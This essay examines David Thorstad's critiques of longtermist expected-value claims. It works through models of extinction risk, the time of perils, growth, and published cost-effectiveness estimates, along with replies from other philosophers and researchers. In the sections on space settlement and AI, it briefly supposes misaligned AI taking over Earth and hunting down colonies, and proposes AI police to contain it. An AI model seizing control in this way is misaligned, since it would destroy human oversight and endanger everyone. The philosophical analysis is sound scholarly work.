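# David Thorstad's critiques of longtermist cost-effectiveness and tractability claims

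## What does Thorstad dispute, and why can a higher risk of extinction make prevention worth less?

Longtermism is, roughly, the view that the best thing people can do today is to benefit people in the far future. Its defenders argue that humanity might last for millions or even billions of years and settle other planets, in which case nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so making extinction even slightly less likely seems to do enormous good.

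The reasoning relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the future could hold a thousand trillion lives, an action that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion is worth a million lives in expectation, and few ways of helping people now could match that expected value.

Longtermists usually speak of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and many of them think it is high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction alone. David Thorstad cites both figures in his paper *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, and names two ideas that longtermists tend to combine. Existential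 risk pessimism is the view that existential risk this century is very high, which he sets at 20% for concreteness. The astronomical value thesis holds that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. Thorstad argues that in most models pessimism counts against the astronomical value thesis, although it seems to support it because large dangers normally deserve more attention than small ones.

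Thorstad is an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University. According to Vanderbilt's profile *David Thorstad*, he worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute after completing a Harvard doctorate in 2020. Much of the academic case for longtermism took shape at that research centre. His second main paper on the subject, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, examines errors in particular published estimates, and he makes related arguments on his blog, Reflective Altruism.

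Thorstad grants the use of expected value and the claim that more happy lives make the world better, then asks what follows when the calculation includes the dangers humanity faces in each century. Other critics of longtermism reject its ethics, denying that creating happy people makes the world better or that tiny probabilities of vast gains should guide decisions. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) wrote that he aimed to meet the pessimist "on her own turf". A longtermist's reply therefore has to address the model or the numbers in it, rather than restate the moral importance of future people.

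### The Simple Model

Thorstad takes the basic model from Ord. (The 2022 version credited Ord and Tom Adamczewski jointly, but Adamczewski wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that the model was Ord's alone.) In the model, every century that humanity survives adds the same value, v. Every century also carries the same per-century risk, r, which is the chance of extinction in that century given survival until then. The model counts only extinction, so nothing of value follows a catastrophe.

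Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

A per-century risk of 20% makes the entire future worth 4v, or as much as four centuries like this one. A risk of 0.1% makes it worth 999v.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, a gain of fr. If humanity does get through, it has the value of this century, v, and then the same prospect it had at the start, v(1 − r)/r. Those two add up to v/r. So the action is worth

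fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth a tenth of the value of a century whether that risk is high or low. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century.

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk makes the same relative cut more likely to save humanity, but also shortens the future that survivors can expect. At a risk of 20%, a 10% relative cut saves humanity in two cases out of a hundred. The survivors still face a 20% risk in every later century, so they can expect five centuries, including this one. At a risk of 0.2%, the same relative cut saves humanity in two cases out of ten thousand, but the survivors can expect five hundred centuries. Both cuts are worth 0.1v. Riley Harris explains the result the same way in a *Summary* of the paper.

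If Thorstad is right, the calculation about a thousand trillion lives is wrong because it multiplies a small probability by the full size of a future that humanity would reach only by surviving every later danger too. If the risk stays constant, preventing extinction this century means that humanity survives the century and then faces the same risk in the next.

The size of fv depends on how much an action lowers the risk. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth. With eight billion people alive, a century holds about 800 billion years of human life, and a trillionth of that is less than ten months of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good. But a 10% cut would be worth some 80 billion years of life, an immense benefit by ordinary standards. The astronomical value thesis is false under the Simple Model, but Thorstad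 accepts that work to prevent extinction may still be quite valuable.

### Changing the assumptions

The Simple Model is crude, and Thorstad goes through the changes that a pessimist might want to make to it.

One objection is that proportional cuts are the wrong measure. Cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be much harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so perhaps the fair comparison is between equal numbers of percentage points. If f is the absolute cut, the action is worth fv/r, so one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. A higher risk, which made no difference to the value of a proportional cut, therefore lowers the value of an absolute one. The value still cannot exceed v, because the cut cannot be larger than the risk itself. Under these assumptions, a higher risk makes prevention worth more only if the same effort removes a larger fraction of a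 big risk than of a small one. That could happen where a big risk has had little attention and easy measures remain, but it is a claim about tractability that a high estimate of the risk does not establish.

A more serious complaint is that v should not be constant, because later centuries may have more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad first lets value grow linearly, so that the second and third centuries are worth 2v and 3v, and then quadratically, so that they are worth 4v and 9v. The value of a proportional cut becomes fv/r with linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth 0.5v in the linear case and 4.5v in the quadratic case. At a risk of 0.2%, the same cut is worth 50v and 49,950v.

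So growth does raise the value of prevention, but far more for an optimist, who thinks the risk is low, than for a pessimist. Growth puts most of the value in late centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk stays high. Faster growth widens the gap. In an appendix, Thorstad tries cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, and the 10% cut is then worth 60.5v at a risk of 20% and about 75 million v at 0.2%. Exponential growth can make the total infinite if it outpaces the risk, but Thorstad dismisses it as a long-run forecast because income per head growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

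An action today might also lower the risk in later centuries. If v is the value of one century and r is the risk of extinction per century, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth only Nv, because the risk then returns to its old level. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century would be worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. This value has no upper limit, because ending all risk permanently would make the future infinitely long. Anything less has only modest value if the risk is high. At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut, which no known policy could promise, is worth 45v.

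In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a guest post on an Oxford ethics blog, Thorstad remarks that defenders of the astronomical value thesis may have been strengthening their opponents' case. If the risk of extinction persists, then the higher they estimate it to be, the smaller the future they can expect to protect.

### The time of perils

Pessimists can avoid this conclusion if high risk is not a standing feature, and many of them do not expect it to last. They believe that humanity acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them, and that if it survives the next few centuries it will be fairly safe. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

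To model it, let the risk be r for N centuries, this one included, and a much lower r* for ever after. A civilisation that has reached safety can expect a future worth v(1 − r*)/r*, by the formula of the Simple Model. Call that amount S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The first term is the value the action adds during the dangerous period, and it can never exceed fv. The second term matters more. In it, fr is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, and S is the value of reaching the end of that period.

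Suppose the present risk is 20%, the cut is 10%, and the dangerous period lasts two centuries. If the later risk is 0.1%, S is 999v and the second term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 16v. If the later risk is 0.01%, S is 9,999v and the cut is worth about 160v. (A sentence in the penultimate draft gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and Thorstad's own table both give 16.) With the same cut and present risk, other combinations of period length and later risk give the following values.

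| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

For prevention to be astronomically valuable, the dangerous period has to be short and the risk afterwards has to be very low. Even if risk later fell from 20% to 1% per century, which would be a great achievement, the cut in this century's risk would be worth less than two centuries of human existence. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the later risk hardly matters, because humanity would almost certainly not survive that long. If both conditions hold, and value also grows over time, Thorstad agrees that prevention may well be astronomically valuable.

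He compares this to a single life. Suppose you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long and happy life ahead if you reach Monday. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. Now suppose the same daily risk lasts all year. Your chance of surviving all 365 days is smaller than one in 10³⁵, so making today a little safer barely improves your chance of reaching old age, and you would do better to enjoy the time you have.

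The formula also shows that a high risk now counts against the astronomical value thesis only if it is likely to continue. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, the 10% cut is worth 160v when the present risk is 20%, but only about 20v when it is 2%. Here a higher risk makes prevention worth more, as common sense suggests. In general, the second term grows with r until r reaches 1/N, which is 50% for two centuries and 20% for five.

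A commenter on the Forum post noted that estimates such as Ord's cover only the years up to 2100, and that the people who made them need not believe the risk will stay anywhere near 20% per century after that. Thorstad conceded that the post's wording was misleading and that many pessimists do hold a time of perils view. He added that his result can be read as showing that they need to hold it. The astronomical value thesis then depends on a forecast about the risk in later centuries, which Thorstad thinks its defenders have not adequately supported.

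### More patterns of risk and growth

Another commenter on the same post challenged the growth assumptions. The commenter argued that a mature civilisation might produce more than a billion times as much value per century as ours, judging by the energy available to it. It might reach that level in a burst of expansion and then stop growing. A logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, would fit that pattern better than a quadratic. Thorstad replied that he had not considered the logistic case and would like to see it worked out.

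Arvo Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, rebuilt the model with years instead of centuries and ran it for twenty scenarios. They combine five growth paths (constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and logistic) with four patterns of risk: constant risk, the time of perils, two "great filters" (dangerous periods, each followed by a safer one), and an exponential decline towards a floor.

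Muñoz Morán also varied how long the benefit of an action lasts. A law that restricts a dangerous technology might survive one election cycle, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. In one worked example on this finer time scale, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. If value stays constant, halving the risk for just five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is.

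Muñoz Morán used a much smaller proportional cut in risk, 0.01%, for the main comparison. The table gives the value of this cut when its effect lasts five years. The unit is one year of the world at its 2023 level, about eight billion people living at 85% of full health and happiness.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
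| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

Much of this supports Thorstad. If value stays constant, the action is worth only about three days of the present world, even under a time of perils. At the rate of decline Muñoz Morán chose, declining risk is scarcely better than constant risk, so a danger that fades slowly does not support the astronomical value thesis. The largest figures require both a time of perils (or its two-filter variant) and fast growth. Under a time of perils, moving from constant to cubic growth multiplies the result by about six million. Adding a second filter reduces the result by only about a fifth, so the thesis does not require the present period of high risk to be humanity's last.

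The results in the logistic column support Thorstad less. The top figure assumes a constant risk of about 20% per century, with no safer period to come, and the tiny five-year cut is still worth 180 years of the present world. Scaled up to Thorstad's usual case, a 10% cut lasting a century, that is roughly 36,000v. The high risk still shortens the future, as it does in every model with constant risk. But if the ceiling is high enough, a small chance of a few centuries near it is worth more than everything in this century. Thorstad's claim that the time of perils is the pessimist's best way out therefore relies on growth staying moderate over the centuries that humanity is likely to survive. It is hard to say whether it would. Thorstad points out that the population is forecast to shrink, and that expansion into space would have to start soon to make a difference. Muñoz Morán considers even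 cubic growth, in which the next century is eight times as valuable as this one, "quite optimistic".

Longer-lasting effects raise all the figures, up to a limit. Under a time of perils with constant value, the cut is worth 0.009 years if it lasts five years, 0.09 years if it lasts fifty and 0.3 years if it lasts two thousand. Muñoz Morán doubts that effects often last beyond fifty years, because political and technical change weakens them and somebody else might have taken the same step a little later anyway.

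Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which summarizes the work, concludes that the value is vast only in certain scenarios, each of which depends on a set of assumptions. But the figures measure only benefits, and setting priorities also requires knowing the costs. The smallest entry in the table, 0.0005 of a year, still amounts to about 3.4 million years of healthy life. Achieving that for ten million dollars would be very cheap by the standards of global health, even without counting benefits in the far future. If it cost a hundred billion dollars, each healthy year would cost nearly 30,000 dollars, and the spending would have to be justified by the more optimistic entries in the table.

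## Will the risk soon fall, and is a small chance that it will enough?

Pessimists think the risk of extinction is high because people have invented technologies that could kill everyone. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how humanity will learn to manage what it invents. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines three explanations: growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space.

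### Wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that people have become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise", and some pessimists hope that wisdom will catch up. Ord treats humanity as a collective agent, still in its infancy, that may develop virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why these virtues would grow or how far they would lower the risk, so he tries to work out what two of them could achieve.

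A national government weighs mainly its own citizens' safety, while a united world would weigh everyone's. But Thorstad writes that many countries already hold 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would multiply the number of people each government looks after by at most twenty. In fact, only China and India exceed 5%, and the factor for the United States would be about 24. Even if the risk also fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1%, the time of perils formula would still give prevention only a modest value. Some countries have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, with some effect on climate policy, but Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

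His estimate of how much unity would lower the risk leaves out rivalry. A united world would have no enemies to arm against, and arms races create much of the danger from nuclear and biological weapons. Ending them might lower the risk by far more than a factor of twenty, but nobody has shown that it would, or that the world will unite to that degree.

### Wealth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, offered an argument in 2020 that does not need people to become wiser. His model divides the economy into one sector that produces consumption, C, and another that produces safety, H:

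C = AᵅL₁, H = BᵅL₂, risk = δCᵋH⁻ᵝ.

L₁ and L₂ are the workers in each sector, A and B are their technologies, and the Greek letters are constants. The risk falls when β times the growth rate of safety exceeds ε times the growth rate of consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. A society that allocates its resources optimally therefore moves workers and research into safety. The risk rises at first, perhaps for several centuries, then falls exponentially towards zero. Economists call the same pattern in pollution an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner warns that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the risk grows too steeply with the economy and safety research yields less and less.

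Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main doubts. First, consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas pessimists worry most about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. The model treats technology as an input to both sectors, so results about consumption may not apply to it. Second, safety research can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids might save the Earth, but Ord thinks people would be more likely to use the technology to send an asteroid towards it.

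Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, answer much of this. They treat technology as the source of danger and still find that optimal policy can produce a Kuznets curve. Faster progress also shortens the time that a society spends at each dangerous level of technology. Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reprints the abstract of a later version, in which the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high", since stopping growth leaves a society exposed to any dangerous technologies that already exist.

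Thorstad's other doubt is harder to answer. The Kuznets curve depends on somebody allocating resources well, but safety is a global public good, so each country pays for its own precautions in full and gets only part of the benefit. Pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on preventing extinction. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a Forum post about the original model, made the related point that a country that fears conquest will build dangerous weapons however rich it is.

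### Space settlement

A civilisation on many planets could survive a disaster that destroyed one of them. However, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000, against 1 in 6 for all risks together. Removing the natural risk would lower the total from 16.67% to 16.66%. Most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a machine able to take over the Earth. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but he expects those to take many millennia. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have only about a 1% chance of lasting two thousand years.

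Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that only a few settlements need to survive. Some groups would leave Earth to escape its dangers, and might cut off all communication to keep out hostile AI. Rendall thinks that if there were ten settlements in the solar system, there would be a reasonable chance that at least some would do this. One commenter objected that present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in ten years, so an AI that had destroyed humanity on Earth could also hunt down the colonies, which would be more fragile. Another expected colonies to rely on advanced technology and perhaps on supplies from Earth. Isolated colonies like Rendall's are possible, but they hardly make it likely that the risk will fall by several orders of magnitude within a few centuries.

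### The route through AI

Thorstad does not assess what many longtermists consider the strongest argument that the risk will soon fall. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk, but he sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. Another of his papers, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, disputes a premise of some versions of the argument, that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that this premise requires implausible assumptions about growth. Even if he is right, AI that improved gradually could still end the time of perils, provided it did so within a few centuries.

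AI has advanced very quickly in 2026, which counts against forecasts that very capable AI is centuries away. However, this progress does not show that such AI, once it existed, would keep the risk of extinction near zero for a very long time.

In a 2022 comment quoted in the Forum's entry *time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman gave reasons to think the risk might soon fall. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Small local supply chains could regrow after a disruption, and colonies in space would survive local disasters. Aligned AI police systems would block misaligned AI and could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thinks that civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach such a state, and that Thorstad's conclusion requires well over 99% confidence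 that it will not.

Most items on Shulman's list deal with one danger each. The claim that safety would last depends mainly on the AI police, which would have to stay reliable and in charge. A bad regime could also use AI police to make itself permanent, so some of the probability of lasting stability belongs to futures with little value.

In a follow-up post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall adds that AI may be a one-off danger. Nuclear war threatens humanity for as long as the weapons exist, but people who survive the arrival of superintelligence may not have to face that risk again. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5–10%. When a commenter asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called it "just my subjective judgement".

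### How much is a 1% chance worth?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that longtermists need only give some credence to the possibility that the risk will fall. Suppose you are 99% confident in a model in which little is at stake, and give 1% to one in which the stakes are enormous. Nearly all the expected value then comes from the 1%. Thorstad had written in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that the time of perils hypothesis "is probably false", and in the published paper he called the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell replies that neither verdict is enough to rule out high stakes. A critic would have to show that the safe future is vanishingly unlikely, or that it is offset by some equally large danger.

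This argument relies on model uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model of the future is right, which can greatly change forecasts of survival. Rendall compares two published estimates of extinction risk, 0.1% and 0.01% a year. At the higher rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years. At the lower rate the chance is about 37%, so someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should put the chance of survival at about 18%. But this does not yet make prevention more valuable, because in the Simple Model a proportional cut in this century's risk is worth the same at either rate. Chappell's argument requires a model in which the risk is high now and very low later.

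Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and one in a million per century afterwards. If this pattern is certain, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000v. If you give the pattern only 1% credence, it still contributes 160v, which is 1,600 times the 0.1v that the cut is worth without any safe period. At a credence of 1 in 10,000 it contributes 1.6v. At 1 in 100,000 it contributes 0.16v, about as much as the cut is worth without a safe period, and at one in a billion it hardly matters. So Chappell is right that "probably false" does not settle the question, but the answer still depends on how small the credence should be.

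If the future is larger, much smaller credences are enough. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) starts from Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² possible future people. He supposes only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and only a 10% chance that people who escape one catastrophe would avoid the others before achieving it. Together these make prevention a hundred times less valuable, which still leaves an expected 10⁵⁰ future people. If v represents about ten billion lives, then 10⁵² lives are worth 10⁴²v, and the credence in such a future would have to fall to about one in 10⁴¹ before the 10% cut in the illustration lost its astronomical value.

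A commenter on the post pointed out that the case for longtermism, which began with dangerous technologies and a large future, now also needs a technology that can remove all the other risks. This will not persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is coming.

### Thorstad's answer

Thorstad (2025) replied to both writers on 26 December in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He describes the gambit as assigning a "nontrivial" probability to a strong claim without offering much new evidence for it. He objects that anyone can name scenarios with high stakes. As an example, he invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Pascal's Wager has the same problem. If a tiny chance of a god who rewards belief is a reason to believe, then a tiny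 chance of a god who punishes belief is a reason not to, so we need an argument about which god is more likely.

He then lists what the time of perils must include to produce the largest estimates. The risk must be 10–20% this century, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stay that low without exception for a million or even a billion years. The estimates usually also assume a huge and happy population. Thorstad writes that this combination does not obviously deserve a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

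Chappell objected in the comments that Thorstad had misread his post, which explained how expected value works and used the 1% as an illustration for readers whose views were close to his own. He said he had not tried to persuade anyone who thinks the right probability is negligible. Thorstad answered that academic readers already understand how uncertainty works, and that he writes "inconclusive" so they can judge for themselves how improbable a hypothesis is. David Mathers, another commenter, reread the paper and agreed that it does not clearly make Chappell's point, but doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood it.

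They also disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Thorstad thinks strong claims about the far future should start with negligible probabilities, because there are countless such claims and they cannot all be true. Chappell thinks this unfairly favors Thorstad's side. In his view, people reasonably start from different views of what is plausible, and anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer an argument. He also finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme, including the apparent assumption that nobody could settle other star systems within two thousand years.

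Thorstad's default suits precise scenarios better than broad ones. Mathers notes that the risk could fall and stay low in many different ways, while the time of carols is absurdly specific. More importantly, people want to survive, will probably want to for millions of years, and can work towards it, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols. This is a good reason to think the time of perils much more likely than the time of carols. It doesn't show how much more likely, because people already want to survive and pessimists still put this century's risk at 20%. Mathers would probably side with Chappell if Thorstad's "very low" probability means less than 1 in 10,000, but thinks such things are extremely hard to assess.

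The fall in risk may not have to be sudden either. A commenter on Chappell's post objected that believing in a vast future means being implausibly sure of surviving each distant century, but withdrew the objection after realising that the risk in the Nth century need only shrink in proportion to 1/N. If the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, then 1/7 and so on, humanity's chance of lasting N centuries is 4/(N + 4), which leaves one chance in 2.5 million of lasting a billion years. But if every century has the same value, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth only about 1.5v over those billion years. If value grows linearly throughout, it is worth about a million v. A gradual decline therefore avoids one strong claim that Thorstad identifies, that risk will fall suddenly, but needs another, that value will keep growing.

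### Shedding zeroes

In *Beyond Longtermism*, which was still a book manuscript at the end of 2025, Thorstad's strategy is "shedding zeroes". He does not expect any single objection to defeat longtermism, but each one removes some orders of magnitude from the value of longtermist projects, until they no longer beat the alternatives. Longtermists often reply to an objection by saying that their case survives the loss of a few zeroes. Thorstad answers that they have to count the losses from all the objections together.

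On a podcast, he gave the example of longtermists conceding eight orders of magnitude over population forecasts and nine over the time of perils, or seventeen in total. One of the hosts posted the passage under Mathers's forum question *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025). In the illustration worth 16,000v, losing five orders of magnitude is enough to bring the benefit down to ordinary size. With 10⁵² people, the same reduction in risk is worth about 10⁴⁰v, and losing seventeen orders of magnitude still leaves 10²³v. Such losses undermine the largest estimates only if the probability of so large a future is itself minute.

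Much smaller discounts can matter to people who refuse to act on tiny probabilities. Philosophers call the opposite view fanaticism. It holds that a tiny chance of something good enough can outweigh any certain but limited benefit. Thorstad's main papers allow for fanaticism because they grant expected value reasoning. One way to reject fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad cites thresholds of 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from the mathematician Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton.

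In the illustration, the 10% cut has a 1.6% chance of being what gets humanity through the two dangerous centuries. With 1% credence in the safe period, the chance that the cut leads to a vast future is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is above every threshold. With a credence of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Condorcet and Borel would ignore that chance and count only the ordinary 0.1v, while Monton would still count the vast future. A more modest project might cut the risk by one part in a million, and even with 1% credence in the safe period, its chance of leading to a vast future is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. A further discount of eight orders of magnitude for doubts about population would put that chance below Monton's threshold too.

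The higher thresholds rule out too much, however. The modest project has only a 2 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction this century, so Condorcet and Borel would also have to ignore the eight billion people it might save. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that it is not fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one in a million risk of death. They also argue that society as a whole can affect the far future with a probability well above one in a million, for instance by spending a billion dollars on AI safety. Thorstad accepts that thresholds may not defeat longtermism when the only uncertainty is of the ordinary empirical kind. But he thinks they can defeat it when the case for longtermism depends on the time of perils, a high present risk and a disputed moral theory all being true.

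## Are published estimates of the value of preventing extinction too high?

Some published estimates put a very high value on preventing extinction. Bostrom values a cut of one-millionth of a percentage point in existential risk at a hundred million lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per expected life saved, whereas the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that saving a life from malaria with bed nets costs about $5,000. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such estimates are often far too high. An estimate may be too high because it treats the risk over the whole future as something people can cut today, leaves out dangers that the project does not affect, or is based on a population that grows as large as its surroundings allow.

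That working paper later appeared in the journal *Ethics*, without "Three" in its title and with a stronger claim in its introduction. The draft said that under many assumptions, correcting the mistakes leaves the value of reducing existential risk "far from astronomical". Thorstad recalls in a Forum comment that a referee found this too weak. The revised sentence says that under many assumptions, short-term projects are more valuable than long-term ones, even in models proposed by leading effective altruists. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.) The revised claim is harder to show, because a benefit can be far from astronomical and still exceed the benefit of bed nets.

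### Bostrom's hundred million lives

Bostrom imagines that humanity stays on Earth for another billion years with a population of one billion. If people live for a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

Thorstad accepts the multiplication and calls the claim misleading, not false. All 10¹⁶ people will live only if humanity survives ten million centuries in a row, so the 10⁻⁸ has to be a cut in cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at least once over the whole billion years. Such a cut adds 10⁻⁸ to the chance of surviving that long, which means the chance must end up at 10⁻⁸ or more. If r is the risk per century and N is ten million,

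(1 − r)ᴺ ≥ 10⁻⁸, so r can be at most about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

(The working paper prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which would make the chance of survival about 10⁻⁷.) Pessimists put this century's risk at 15–20%, about 100,000 times higher. A reduction that looks tiny therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can influence much.

Replying in comments on the Forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Toby Ord points out that Bostrom's intervention only has to help humanity through the present danger, not bring about this fall itself, because later generations may make themselves safe by other means. Ord thinks Bostrom needs only a small chance that they will, "say 1 in 1 million", and Ord's own best guess is much higher. Very low risks do occur in nature, since the nautilus has survived for 500 million years.

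Ord is right about what the intervention has to do, but the value of doing it depends heavily on the size of the small chance, q, that people who get through this century will last the full billion years. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ adds about q × 10⁸ lives from futures of that length. If q is 10%, that is ten million lives, a tenth of Bostrom's figure. If q is one in a million, it is a hundred lives, not much more than the eighty that the same cut would save, in expectation, among the eight billion people now alive. Bostrom could make up the difference by counting space settlement, which his example leaves out. Otherwise his figure depends on a substantial q, and Thorstad and Ord disagree about q for the same reasons they disagree about the time of perils.

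Ord also objects to the word "mistakes" in Thorstad's title, which alludes to "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", where the philosopher Derek Parfit criticised common ways of working out how much good or harm each person does. Ord fairly describes Thorstad as questioning forecasts of risk and population rather than the moral part of the longtermist calculation. A bad forecast can inflate an estimate as much as a bad moral principle can, but to show that Bostrom made a mistake, Thorstad has to show that Bostrom's forecast is unreasonable, and offering an alternative forecast does not do that by itself.

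### A $250 billion biosecurity programme

Thorstad's main example of ignoring background risk comes from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which he calls the most-cited discussion of existential risk from biology. They imagine a programme that costs C = $250 billion and cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by R = 1% of its original level. N is the expected number of such catastrophes per century without the programme, and L is the number of years of life each would destroy. They set L at 10¹⁶, which assumes a population of ten billion for a million years. The cost of saving a year of life is then C/(NLR).

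Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimate N, the risk of human extinction from biological threats, in three ways. Their Model 3 puts it between 0.005% and 0.014% per century, which means their biosecurity programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the programme looks like excellent value.

The value of L is based on the assumption that humanity will last a million years if it avoids a biological catastrophe. But suppose the total risk from all sources is 20% in every century. As in the Simple Model, survivors can then expect only five centuries, or 5 × 10¹² years of life. That is 2,000 times less than 10¹⁶, so each year of life costs 2,000 times as much.

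Thorstad reaches this result in two steps. Let b be the biological risk per century and r the total risk. If the programme lowers biological risk by 1% in every future century, it adds

10¹² × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)]

years of life, and Model 3 gives $7,100 to $20,000 for each. If it lowers biological risk only in this century, it adds 10¹² × 0.01b/r years, and the range becomes $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad takes Millett and Snyder-Beattie to mean a cut in every century. Their formula counts the catastrophes of a single century, however, so the one-century version seems the closer comparison. The table gives the cost of a year of life in dollars, with two of Thorstad's printed entries for Model 1 corrected.

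| Model | Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk 20%, cut in every century | Total risk 20%, cut this century only | Total risk 1%, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% to 2% | 0.125 to 0.50 | 50 to 200 | 250 to 1,000 | 25 to 50 |
| 2 | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 60,000 to 3.1 million | 3,000 to 150,000 |
| 3 | 0.005% to 0.014% | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 35,000 to 100,000 | 1,800 to 5,000 |

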